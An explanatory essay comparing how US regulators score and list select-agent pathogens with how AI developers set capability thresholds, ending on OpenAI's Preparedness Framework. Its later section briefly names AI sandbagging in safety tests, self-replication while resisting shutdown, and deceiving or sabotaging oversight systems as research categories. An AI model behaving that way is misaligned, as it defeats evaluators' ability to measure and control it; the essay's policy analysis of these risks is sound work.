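# Severity, spread and countermeasures as criteria for restricting AI capabilities

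## What control lists and capability thresholds are

Governments restrict who may keep certain pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to work with plague bacteria must register with the federal government, submit its staff to background checks and admit inspectors. Most other bacteria are not subject to these requirements. Officials decide which organisms to restrict by considering how much harm each one does, how it spreads, and what can prevent or treat the illness. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have had to make partly similar decisions. They decide which model abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, require extra protection, and how strong an ability must be before that protection is necessary.

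A control list is an official list of named items that carry legal duties for anyone who possesses, uses or transfers them. A capability threshold is a level of capability, described in advance, at which an AI model must have extra safeguards.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In everyday speech, people use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" almost interchangeably, but they mean different things. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a garden pond. The harm would be a child drowning. The risk combines how likely the drowning is with how bad it would be, so it also depends on factors such as whether small children live nearby, whether the gate latches and whether anybody is watching. A fence lowers the risk but leaves the hazard in place, whereas filling in the pond removes the hazard.

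Severity is the part of risk that describes how much harm follows if the hazard is realised, regardless of how likely that is. A deep pond that nobody visits therefore combines high severity with low risk. Control lists and capability thresholds both start from the hazard. Smallpox virus, for example, is on the American list no matter who holds it, and the locks and background checks that follow from listing reduce the risk, as a fence around the pond would.

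### The Select Agent Program

The American list grew out of a 1995 case in which authorities arrested a microbiologist who had bought three vials of the plague bacterium by mail, and a court convicted him of mail and wire fraud, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*. He had given false reasons for buying the vials. *Catching bugs*, a study by Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) of what the program can teach AI regulators, points out that no nationwide rules then covered laboratories that used such organisms.

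Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the biological agents and toxins that could threaten public health and to regulate their transfer. HHS delegated this work to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the listed items became known as select agents. Congress also stated in the act's findings, which appear in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, that people with legitimate objectives should keep their access to the agents for clinical and research purposes. The program therefore had two conflicting aims from the start.

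The rules under the 1996 act, in force from April 1997, applied only to facilities that sent or received select agents, so they did not cover a laboratory that kept a culture but never shipped it. In October 2001, somebody posted four letters containing anthrax. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, and cleaning the contaminated offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's short history *Bioterrorism*. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that month, which set criteria for who may not have access to select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which is still the program's legal basis, followed in June 2002. It extended control from transfer to possession and use, gave the Department of Agriculture its own list of threats to animals and plants, and, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *History of FSAP*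 (2023) explains, required security measures against theft and misuse in addition to biosafety measures against accidents.

The list now has 63 entries, by a count of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List*. The health department alone regulates 36 of them, the agriculture department alone regulates 13 animal pathogens and six plant pathogens, and the two departments share eight that threaten both people and animals. The program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) describes the most recent revision, which removed five agents and moved Nipah virus into the strictest class, effective January 2025.

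Laboratories may work with a listed agent if they meet the requirements in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the online text of the federal regulation. A laboratory needs a certificate of registration, which lasts at most three years and covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities. It must appoint a Responsible Official who is physically present and has the authority to ensure compliance. Anyone who handles a select agent, or could get hold of one, needs government approval, which depends on an FBI check. The laboratory must also write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, hold drills at least once a year, and report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and serious cases can lead to civil or criminal penalties. In 2024 the program had 230 registered entities and carried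 out 196 inspections.

Exemptions keep the system from applying to ordinary medicine. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the finding and then destroys or properly transfers the material. HHS can also exclude a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat.

For its first fifteen years or so, the program had no formal top tier. In 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to rank the agents and consider shortening the list. The resulting rule, issued in October 2012, created Tier 1 for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could do the most damage, whether by killing or injuring large numbers of people, crippling the economy or essential services, or badly shaking the public's trust. Fifteen of the 63 entries are now in Tier 1, including anthrax, Ebola and plague. A laboratory that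 holds a Tier 1 agent must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards. It must also have at least three security barriers, an intrusion detection system, and either guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes or barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive. Laboratories that hold smallpox virus also need a fourth barrier, and anyone who works with the virus unescorted must have a Top Secret clearance.

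The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003 there has been no confirmed theft from a registered entity, no death among laboratory workers, and no reported illness among the general public from regulated work. This is weak evidence that the program works, since such events would be rare in any case and the record comes from the regulator itself. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite stronger evidence: by 2016, when about 300 entities were registered, the program had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. They infer that risky practice would occur by default and that the program has made it less likely. The figure does show that inspectors find real violations, but how much harm they have averted is unknown.

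### The criteria in the statute

The health department's list has a single overall standard. An agent belongs on it if it has "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". In judging whether it does, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must, under the U.S. Code, consider four things:

- the effect on human health of exposure to the agent or toxin;
- how contagious it is, and by what routes it reaches people;
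- whether drugs and vaccines against the illness are available, and how well they work;
- any other criteria the Secretary finds appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups.

The Secretary must also consult other federal departments and outside scientific experts, and review the list at least every two years. A parallel provision, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, requires the Secretary of Agriculture to keep the list for animal and plant health.

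The statute requires officials to "consider" the criteria but sets no weights or pass mark, so officials have had to devise their own scoring methods. An agent can be listed despite a low rating on one criterion. Ricin, for example, is on the list even though it is a poison that does not pass from person to person.

Two decisions from 2012 show how the criteria are applied. In the rule that created Tier 1, CDC (2012) added the SARS coronavirus to its control list. The SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 had reached 29 countries, made more than 8,000 people ill and killed 774. CDC cited the virus's high pathogenicity, the lack of any vaccine or proven treatment, its impact on the public health system, and the concern that few people would be immune because the virus was no longer circulating. The same rule removed herpes B virus, a monkey virus that does not pass easily to people and is unlikely to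 spread between them. Few human infections had been recorded, and several licensed antiviral drugs were available.

When CDC first proposed listing the SARS virus in 2009, all ten comments it received, from universities, public health laboratories, companies and government facilities, opposed the listing. They argued that the cost and paperwork would keep expert researchers away from the virus and so leave the public less safe. Three later comments supported the listing, and CDC agreed with them. Up to 38 unregistered institutions then had to register, hand over their material or destroy it. The objection is serious because the four criteria do not explicitly include the burden a listing places on research. Congress addressed that burden elsewhere in the statute by telling the Secretary to provide for the "appropriate availability" of listed agents for research and education.

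### Frontier models and safety frameworks

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical parameters, or weights, that a computer has adjusted by training on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. This class is awkward to put on a list because it changes whenever a better model appears, whereas plague has been a select agent under the same name for decades.

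A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which capabilities it watches for and what it does when they appear. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first company tried it out that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such documents, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

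These documents began as voluntary promises, but the law now requires some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice accompanying the AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has already reached, so signatories have to decide what to do about a dangerous ability before it appears.

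Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain capability thresholds, which developers set in broadly the same way. A developer begins with a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI system could lead to severe harm, and sets the threshold at the capabilities a model would need to make that path possible. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common subjects. OpenAI, for example, set one of its thresholds at the point where a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The developer then tests its models, usually before release and often during training and after release. If a model comes close to the threshold, the developer tightens security around the weights and limits what users can get from the model. Most of the frameworks also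 describe conditions for halting deployment or development when the protections are not ready.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is something a model can do or help a person do. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software and break in through it has that capability even if it has never attacked anything. A propensity is something the model tends to do when it is free to act, such as breaking into a system that nobody asked it to touch while working on an unrelated task. A model safeguard is a measure the developer applies to the model or to access to it, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code or a rule that only vetted customers may use the model.

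A safeguard restricts access to a model's capabilities without removing them. A thief who copies the weights gets the capabilities without the developer's filter, which helps explain why eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include measures to protect the weights. Safeguards also complicate testing, since a model that refuses dangerous requests can appear unable to fulfil them. Seven of the frameworks therefore commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during evaluation.

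Propensity fits the comparison with pathogens less well, because nothing in the select agent criteria corresponds to it. Developers have mostly written their thresholds in terms of capability. The European code requires its risk tiers to be based on capabilities but allows signatories to consider propensities too.

A select agent's effect on health resembles the severity of the harm a capability makes possible. Contagion corresponds to the spread of a capability to more people or models through release, theft, copying or independent development. Vaccines and drugs have rough counterparts in model safeguards and in defences outside the model, such as software patches. But a select agent is a physical thing that a laboratory can identify, count and lock in a freezer, while a capability is a property of a model that evaluators have to infer from tests, and the same capability may serve a vaccine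 researcher and a poisoner. A government also decides what goes on the select agent list, whereas AI developers have so far written most of their own thresholds. These differences raise the question of whether criteria made for pathogens can identify the AI capabilities that need restricting.

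## How dangerous pathogens are scored and listed

Anyone who borrows the select agent criteria for another kind of hazard also needs a method for combining them. The American statute does not specify how to weigh a disease that kills most of the people who catch it but hardly spreads against one that spreads quickly but kills few. Officials and their scientific advisers have tried plus-sign ratings, a formula, weighted scores and a decision tree. These methods can give different results for the same agent even when everyone agrees on the facts about the disease.

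### Plus signs and three categories

In 1999, as part of a congressional effort to prepare for biological terrorism, CDC had to decide which diseases the health system should prepare for first. On 3 and 4 June it gathered specialists in infectious disease, public health, intelligence and law enforcement. Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents*, describe how the group went through five existing lists, including the select agent list of the time, and picked out the agents that seemed most threatening to civilians. The participants judged each agent in four areas:

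- its impact on public health, meaning how much illness and death it causes;
- its potential to reach a large population, including by passing from person to person;
- public perception, meaning how much fear and civil disruption it might cause;
- the special preparation it would demand of the health system, such as stockpiles of medicine.

The group left out genetically engineered agents, whose properties nobody could predict. It also had no information about which agents attackers were more likely to use, so the results describe the severity of a large attack but not its probability.

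After the meeting, CDC staff looked for rules that other people could apply with the same results, and published them in an appendix, *Risk-Matrix Analysis Process Used to Evaluate Potential Biological Threat Agents* (2002). For illness, a disease received one plus if doctors could treat many patients at home and two if most would need a hospital. For death, it received three pluses if at least half of untreated people would die, two for 21 to 49 percent, and one for 20 percent or less. For spread between people, it received one plus if it spread mainly by contact, two if mainly through the air, three if both, and zero if the risk was low or absent.

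Fear is harder to measure, so the staff estimated it by counting headlines over a year from about 233 newspapers and 70 radio and television sources. A disease with fewer than five headlines scored zero, and one with more than 45 received three pluses. For special preparation, a disease received one plus for each of three needs: a stockpile of medicines, better surveillance and education, and faster laboratory diagnosis.

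Four of the diseases show how the ratings worked out. CDC also rated the potential for large-scale release, which the table omits.

| Disease | Illness | Death | Spread between people | Public perception | Special preparation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | + | ++ | +++ | +++ | +++ | A |
| Botulism | ++ | +++ | 0 | ++ | +++ | A |
| Glanders | ++ | +++ | 0 | 0 | ++ | B |
| Brucellosis | + | + | 0 | + | ++ | B |

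Category A holds the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties, and most of them require broad preparation. Category B agents generally cause less illness and death and need narrower improvements, for example in laboratory diagnosis. Category C holds agents that did not seem to pose a high risk at the time but might turn out to as scientists learned more about them.

Rotz and colleagues describe an "overall evaluation" of the ratings but give no formula for converting the pluses into a category. A high rating on one criterion could therefore make up for a low rating on another. For example, botulism reached Category A despite a zero for spread between people.

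CDC placed glanders, a disease mainly of horses, one category below botulism, although their ratings differed only in public perception and special preparation. A year's count of news headlines may therefore have helped to separate two diseases that CDC rated as equally deadly. Such a count is easy to repeat, but it depends on what newspapers happened to cover that year. The bacterium that causes glanders is now a Tier 1 select agent.

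These categories were meant for planning, so a pathogen's rating can change as preparations improve. Smallpox rated highly for special preparation partly because the country needed more vaccine. Rotz and colleagues expected that rating to fall once the country had stockpiled enough, even though the virus would be just as dangerous.

### The European formula

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the European Commission set up a task force on bioterrorism, which began work in May 2002. It wanted a ranking that reflected how common each disease was in Europe and how well European health services could cope. Tegnell, Van Loock and colleagues (2006), in *Biological weapons*, describe the result: a spreadsheet, later a web tool, in which experts filled in the same set of variables for every agent. The tool combined the variables into one number. Tian and Zheng (2014), in *Comparison and Analysis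 of Biological Agent Category Lists*, print the formula as

T = (B × M × A × D) − Tr + C

The letters have the following meanings:

- T is the threat level.
- B is a baseline score. It covers the burden of disease, deaths, spread from a single source, spread from person to person, and public perception, much as CDC's ratings do.
- M is mortality.
- A is the ability to spread through the air.
- D is dissemination. It rises with the share of Europeans who are susceptible and with spread between people. It falls if the disease is already common in Europe, because doctors would recognise an outbreak sooner.
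- Tr is the availability of drugs and vaccines, with a larger deduction where a treatment acts on the cause of the disease.
- C is creation potential, meaning how readily somebody could obtain and produce the agent.

This formula includes deaths twice, in B and M, and spread between people twice, in B and D. The task force did this to make deadly and contagious diseases count for much more than others.

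Multiplying also means that an agent needs reasonably high ratings on every factor to get a high score, whereas a high sum can come from two or three very high ratings. For example, a hypothetical agent rated 2 on each of the four factors in the bracket has a sum of 8 and a product of 16. Raising one rating to 4 increases the sum by a quarter, to 10, but doubles the product, to 32. Lowering one rating to 0 instead leaves a sum of 6 but makes the product 0, whatever the other three ratings are.

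A single factor can reduce the product to zero only if the scale includes zero. If the lowest rating is 1, a weak factor keeps the product low but above zero. In the European ranking, a lack of contagion evidently didn't keep a disease out of the highest group, which includes anthrax and botulism, both of which CDC had rated zero for spread between people. D also includes the share of the population that is susceptible, which can be large even for a disease that doesn't spread between people.

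Tr and C are outside the bracket, so they are added rather than multiplied. If a good drug takes 10 points off, an agent with a product of 16 loses more than half its score, while one with a product of 32 loses less than a third. Multiplying by a treatment factor would instead have cut both scores by the same proportion. Judging by a test with SARS, the deduction must have been substantial in practice. Based on what was known early in the outbreak, the SARS virus scored about as high as some of the haemorrhagic fever viruses. With a specific drug or a vaccine, its score dropped to the level of cholera and seasonal influenza.

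Baseline scores could reach 20,000 points, which suggests more precision than the method had. Tegnell and colleagues report that the task force set the weights by consensus and adjusted them until known threats scored high and diseases it considered relatively harmless scored low. That is a sensible way to tune a tool, but it means a known threat's high score is not independent evidence that the threat is serious. The task force seems to have recognised these limits, since it sorted the agents into five groups and listed those in the two highest alphabetically to allow for uncertainty in the calculation. Where data were missing, it generally treated the agent as more of a threat.

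Tian and Zheng compared American, European and Russian lists and found that anthrax, plague, tularaemia, smallpox and Marburg virus are in the top group of all three. The lists differ on less notorious agents. The glanders bacterium is in the top group in Europe and Russia but in Category B in the United States. Influenza is in the top group in Russia and the second in Europe, but it was not in CDC's categories.

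Pathogen lists differ partly because governments consider different factors. The Russian list uses ten, including whether doctors can diagnose the disease quickly. The purpose of a list matters at least as much. For laboratory safety, the U.S. National Institutes of Health groups pathogens by the danger to laboratory workers and the people around them, and it puts anthrax in the second of four risk groups, well below Ebola. For defence against a deliberate attack, U.S. officials put both in Category A.

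### Fifteen criteria and 73 pathogens

CDC had relied on experts to rank the agents when it reviewed the select agent list. In 2022 a team funded by the Department of Homeland Security published a test of a more systematic approach. The team used multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods in which people rate each option on several criteria, give each criterion a weight, and add up the weighted ratings.

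The researchers divided the statute's criteria into 15 narrower ones, such as the case fatality rate (the share of patients who die), the rate of transmission, the availability of medical countermeasures and the burden on the health care system. They used the published literature to write a fact sheet on each of 73 pathogens. Of these, 36 were select agents and nine had once been on the list. Laboratories handle most of the others under strict precautions, although the health department does not list them. Including unlisted pathogens improved on CDC's earlier rankings, which had left them out to spare the experts extra work and so could not show whether an unlisted pathogen scored higher than a listed one.

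The team rated each pathogen from 0 (lowest concern) to 10 (highest) on every criterion, with written definitions for the even-numbered scores. Scientists who worked with the pathogen then checked the facts and the ratings. This check mattered because, where human data were missing, the team had borrowed figures from related organisms or animal studies, which sometimes pushed scores up. Whitewater Arroyo virus, for example, looked threatening on borrowed data until reviewers questioned whether it makes people ill at all.

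The researchers also adjusted fatality rates for diseases in which most cases are mild, and they held down the severity ratings of diseases with fewer than ten known cases, since hospitals tend to report only the worst cases. The European task force had instead treated a lack of knowledge as a reason for concern. Both choices are defensible, but a poorly understood virus will rank higher in one system than in the other because the two treat missing evidence differently.

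To set the weights, 13 experts ranked the 15 criteria by importance. Ten of them put the case fatality rate first. The vulnerability of special populations came fourteenth on average, although Congress had singled out children and other vulnerable groups in the statute. The experts disagreed too much to produce an exact order, so the team sorted the criteria into three groups with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The five criteria with a weight of 3 were the case fatality rate, the degree of pathogenicity (how readily the organism causes disease), the severity of illness, the rate of transmission and the availability of countermeasures. The next four had a weight of 2 and the last six a weight of 1.

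If *a* is a pathogen's rating on a criterion and *w* is the weight of that criterion, the score is

score = (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*a*₁₅) ÷ 10(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₁₅)

The divisor is the total for an imaginary pathogen rated 10 on every criterion, so final scores run from 0 to 1. With these weights, the five most important criteria carry 15 of the 29 units of weight, or just over half, compared with a third if all criteria were weighted equally.

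The team first tried a single ranking with equal weights. Tier 1 agents scored between 0.64 and 0.77, most other select agents between 0.45 and 0.70, and unlisted pathogens between 0.09 and 0.56. This order roughly matches the existing list, but the ranges overlap, and the scores have no sharp break where a regulator could set a cutoff.

A single total also doesn't show why an agent scored as it did, so the researchers split the criteria into two groups and plotted one score against the other. The horizontal axis showed how easy an attack would be, and the vertical axis showed its consequences, including how far medicine could limit them. Agents of high concern on both scores fall in the upper right, which the team treated as the region for listing.

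With weights of 3:2:1, the researchers could set this region's boundaries, at 0.41 and 0.42, so that every unlisted pathogen fell outside, but eight listed agents did too. These were the Pasteur strain of anthrax, three species of *Brucella*, two subtypes of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus, and the species of *Clostridium* that produce botulinum toxin. The last is a Tier 1 agent. Its toxin is extremely poisonous, but it received low ratings on many of the consequence criteria because infections with the bacterium are rare and its spores are common in soil.

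To test whether the result depended on the choice of weights, the team generated thousands of random sets of weights, letting the first two groups count for up to 100 times as much as the third. It also added four imaginary agents that clearly do not belong on any list, such as one that scores 10 on nearly everything to do with production but cannot infect humans. It rejected any set of weights that put one of these agents in the listing region. With new boundaries of 0.36 and 0.56, about 97 percent of the sets passed. Twenty agents were inside the region under every remaining set, and six more were inside under at least 45 percent of them. Only two others ever entered it, each under fewer than 10 percent of the sets.

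How the team grouped the criteria affected the results more than the size of the weights did. The team repeated the exercise with only three criteria in the top group, which moved transmission and countermeasures down to the second. The SARS virus had fallen inside the listing region with 60 percent of the weightings, and now did so with only 7 percent. Highly pathogenic H5N1 bird flu rose from none to 67 percent. CDC had listed the SARS virus in 2012 partly because no vaccine or proven treatment existed, and whether the virus falls inside the listing region appears to depend on how much the lack of countermeasures counts.

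The researchers concluded that their method reproduced the official list well. They counted the agents that CDC was then proposing to drop as already dropped, which left the Venezuelan virus as the main disagreement apart from *Clostridium*. The agreement is real but less impressive than it sounds, because the team drew its first boundaries after seeing where the listed agents were, and the program had chosen the experts who reviewed the fact sheets. The method is more useful for showing which agents are close to the boundary and which rating put them there. *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework* has since taken a similar approach to the agriculture department's list, rating animal pathogens on 21 criteria, including their potential economic impact.

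### A tree that works by veto

The 2022 team was uneasy about adding up scores because two agents can reach the same total in very different ways, and one of them may have a flaw that no other property can make up for. An organism that does not infect people is no threat to them, however long it survives in storage. Someone planning an attack would discard an option with such a flaw rather than average the flaw against the option's strengths.

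The researchers therefore built a second tool, a logic tree, and recommended applying it before the weighted score. The tree tests an agent against nine criteria, each with its own threshold. An agent that misses any threshold drops out as a low concern, and the rest remain candidates for listing. A rating of 0 or 2 was typically low enough to rule an agent out. The plot instead uses weighted scores, so a strong rating on one criterion can offset a weak rating on another.

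The tree can also include questions unrelated to how dangerous an agent is. Its first question is how regulation would affect public health work. This question rules out the virus that causes COVID-19, because listing it during the pandemic would have burdened hospitals, test laboratories and vaccine developers when they most needed to handle it. The weighted score did not account for this. One could add a criterion for the burden of regulation, but a sufficiently dangerous agent's scores on the other criteria would outweigh it.

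The tree excluded the same eight listed agents as the plot did. Both tools used the same fact sheets, so an error in the facts would have affected both results, and their agreement shows mainly that the exclusion of these eight agents does not depend on the method. The researchers name the rate of transmission among the tree's criteria, but anthrax passed, so the tree cannot have vetoed every agent that does not spread between people.

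### Two invented agents under different rules

The difference between the rules is easier to see with fewer criteria. Suppose officials rate two imaginary agents from 0 to 10 on severity, spread and lack of countermeasures, with 10 as the worst. Agent A is deadly and nearly untreatable but does not spread, so it scores 10, 0 and 8. Agent B is moderately bad on all three criteria and scores 6, 6 and 6.

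| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 10 + 0 + 8 = 18 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | Tie |
| Weights 3:2:1 | 30 + 0 + 8 = 38 | 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 | A ranks higher |
| Weights 3:3:1 | 30 + 0 + 8 = 38 | 18 + 18 + 6 = 42 | B ranks higher |
| Product | 10 × 0 × 8 = 0 | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 | A drops out |
| Veto below 3 | Fails on spread | Passes all three | A drops out |

The facts about both agents are the same in every row. Under weighted scoring, A ranks first when twice the weight on severity plus the weight on countermeasures exceeds three times the weight on spread. Weights of 3:2:1 for severity, spread and countermeasures barely meet that condition, with 7 against 6. An official who thinks spread matters as much as severity will rank B first, and officials who disagree about the weights cannot use the experts' ratings to determine who is right.

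A criterion can safely carry a veto only if the harm cannot happen without it. An epidemic requires spread, but a poison harms people without passing from one to another. Ricin and botulinum toxin both resemble Agent A, and a veto on contagion would take them off the American list, where Congress and the CDC evidently want them.

A wrong rating can also matter more under a veto. If an expert mistakenly gives Agent B a 2 for spread, its simple sum falls from 18 to 14, which might still be enough for listing, but the veto excludes it. This is a serious drawback where the facts are poor, as they are for many rare viruses. A weighted score has the opposite weakness, since an agent with one disqualifying property can stay on the list because its other ratings are high.

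### The rule that took effect in January 2025

*Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2024) is the health department's final rule on the latest revision of the list and gives the reasons for it. CDC considered the same 15 factors that the 2022 team had scored, from the case fatality rate to the burden on health care, but it explained its decisions in words and did not use a total score to justify any of them.

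CDC first asked for comments in March 2020, and an advisory committee of federal experts then met seven times before the end of that year. The formal proposal followed in January 2024 and the final rule in December, almost five years after the first notice, although the review cycle is two years.

The easiest decision was to remove three species of *Brucella*, which infect livestock and wildlife and can cause a long feverish illness in people. Of the 335 comments on the 2020 notice, 325 supported removing one or more of the species and two favoured keeping them. In 2024 another 37 comments supported removing all three, and none objected. CDC's reasons were that few patients die, the bacteria rarely pass between people, and effective treatments exist. Because the main criteria all favoured removal, any sensible rule for combining them would have led to the same decision.

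The comments were mostly about the drawbacks of keeping the bacteria on the list. Researchers wrote that the restrictions had slowed development of diagnostic tests and wildlife vaccines and had discouraged people from entering the field. Livestock groups complained that existing tests gave false positives and threatened farmers' businesses. APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's animal and plant health service, likewise presented the removal as a way to speed up research on vaccines and diagnostics. CDC's stated reasons cover only the criteria in the statute, so it is hard to tell how much this argument influenced the decision.

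CDC also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, although nine of the ten people and groups that commented opposed the move. Eight of them said that the case for Nipah was no stronger than for other viruses on the list that need the highest laboratory precautions. CDC replied that Nipah passes between people, kills an estimated 40 to 100 percent of patients and often leaves survivors with neurological damage. That explains why Nipah is dangerous, but not how it compares with those other viruses. The 2022 study offers some support for CDC's decision, since Nipah consistently scored alongside the Tier 1 agents. The move also created little extra work for laboratories, because every laboratory registered for Nipah already held another Tier 1 agent and had the required security in place.

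CDC proposed removing botulinum-producing *Clostridium* from Tier 1 and leaving only the toxin there, because the bacterium does not normally cause disease. Nine of 14 comments supported the change and three opposed it. In the final rule, CDC repeated that the bacterium does not meet the Tier 1 standard but kept it there for administrative reasons. Because the bacterium makes the toxin, laboratories would have had to follow stricter rules for some steps of an experiment than for others, and inspectors would have struggled to check compliance. None of the scoring methods described here has a criterion for how easily rules can be followed or enforced.

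Of the eight listed agents that fell outside the listing region in 2022, the rule removed three and kept five, including one in the top tier. In its 2020 notice, CDC had also asked about dropping the Q fever and typhus bacteria and the Pasteur strain of anthrax, but it did not propose removing them. The scores seem to have been useful for finding candidates, but people made the decisions, sometimes for reasons the scores did not reflect.

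No agents appear to have been added to or removed from the list since January 2025. CDC left the other half of its 2024 proposal, which covers matters such as reporting discovered agents, for a separate rule. In September 2026 it asked for comments on a new standard form for these reports, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a notice from a workplace-training publisher. If CDC keeps to the statute's two-year interval this time, the next revision of the list should come around the beginning of 2027.

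## How AI developers choose capabilities and set thresholds

CDC judged each organism against criteria set by Congress, whereas AI developers mostly set their own. OpenAI has published the criteria it uses to decide which capabilities to watch, so its reasoning is easier to compare with the scoring of pathogens.

### OpenAI's five tests

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI calls the capabilities it watches most closely Tracked Categories. To become one, a capability has to create a risk that passes five tests:

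- plausible: a path of cause and effect leads from the capability to a severe harm;
- measurable: evaluators can test for abilities that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
- net new: people could not already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little expertise, using the tools that existed without frontier AI, for example those of 2021;
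- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a workable way to repair it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that a capability has to pass all five tests, so failing one is enough to exclude it, as in the logic tree for pathogens. A capability that easily passed four tests but that nobody could measure would not become a Tracked Category. The 2022 team defined a scale for each of its criteria, whereas OpenAI gives a numerical cutoff only for severity and decides through what it calls a "holistic risk assessment". Outsiders therefore cannot see how close the decision on a borderline capability was.

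Two of OpenAI's tests resemble criteria in the American statute on select agents. Severity corresponds to an agent's effect on human health, and irremediability to a lack of drugs and vaccines. The second match is loose because OpenAI's fifth test covers harms that are either immediate or irremediable. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for two days would meet it because patients would suffer immediately, even if engineers could restore every system. CDC, however, counts an effective treatment as a reason for less concern no matter how quickly the disease acts. OpenAI has no test for contagion or any other kind of spread. Congress did not include criteria for whether a harm is new or whether officials can measure it.

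OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's safety framework, published two months earlier, influenced the tests. Meta asked whether an outcome was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability appears to be OpenAI's addition, and it is the hardest of the five tests to justify as a requirement, since a harm can happen whether or not anyone has a test for it. But a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI handles this conflict by keeping a second list.

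### What passed and what OpenAI left for research

Three capabilities met OpenAI's criteria: helping with biological and chemical work that could lead to weapons, cybersecurity (both attack and defence), and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI had earlier treated it as part of a broader category called model autonomy, but made it a separate category because a rapid acceleration of AI progress would be hard to follow and might be impossible to undo.

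Five others became Research Categories. For these OpenAI develops threat models and tests but sets no thresholds yet:

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, which is performing differently in a safety test from the way the model performs in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources while resisting shutdown;
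- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving or sabotaging the systems that oversee the model;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards by propensity as well as ability, which is still unusual.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of the veto. Their severity is not in doubt. OpenAI explains that a builder would need classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The need for fissile material affects how plausible it is that a model would make the difference. The secrecy affects only what OpenAI can measure, not how destructive the weapons are.

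Capabilities on the second list still affect what OpenAI requires. If a model reaches a threshold in any tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If testers suspect the model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, they must find a way around it or assume that the model is more capable than its results suggest. This softens the veto considerably, because OpenAI still takes account of a capability that fails one criterion.

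### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. The 2025 version left it off both lists. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would deal with persuasion through the rules that govern its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

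Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this reasoning fails for the most capable models. The 2023 framework had set the Critical level of persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argued that no society could expect to cope with that, even with advance warning. Mowshowitz accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI should handle weaker forms of persuasion, but thought a preparedness framework should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. He also put the question to o3, an OpenAI model. Its response described the company's argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A model's response is weak evidence, but restoring the category is a sensible suggestion.

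Mowshowitz makes the stronger argument about tracking. Even when a risk calls for action by society, developers still need to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI accepts this elsewhere in the same document. For its highest biological threshold, it promises to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness, but it still tracks biology. The severity argument is stronger for the models of 2025, whose influence may well have fallen short of OpenAI's high bar. But a threshold describes an ability that models do not have yet, and the ability described in 2023 could plausibly lead to very severe harm.

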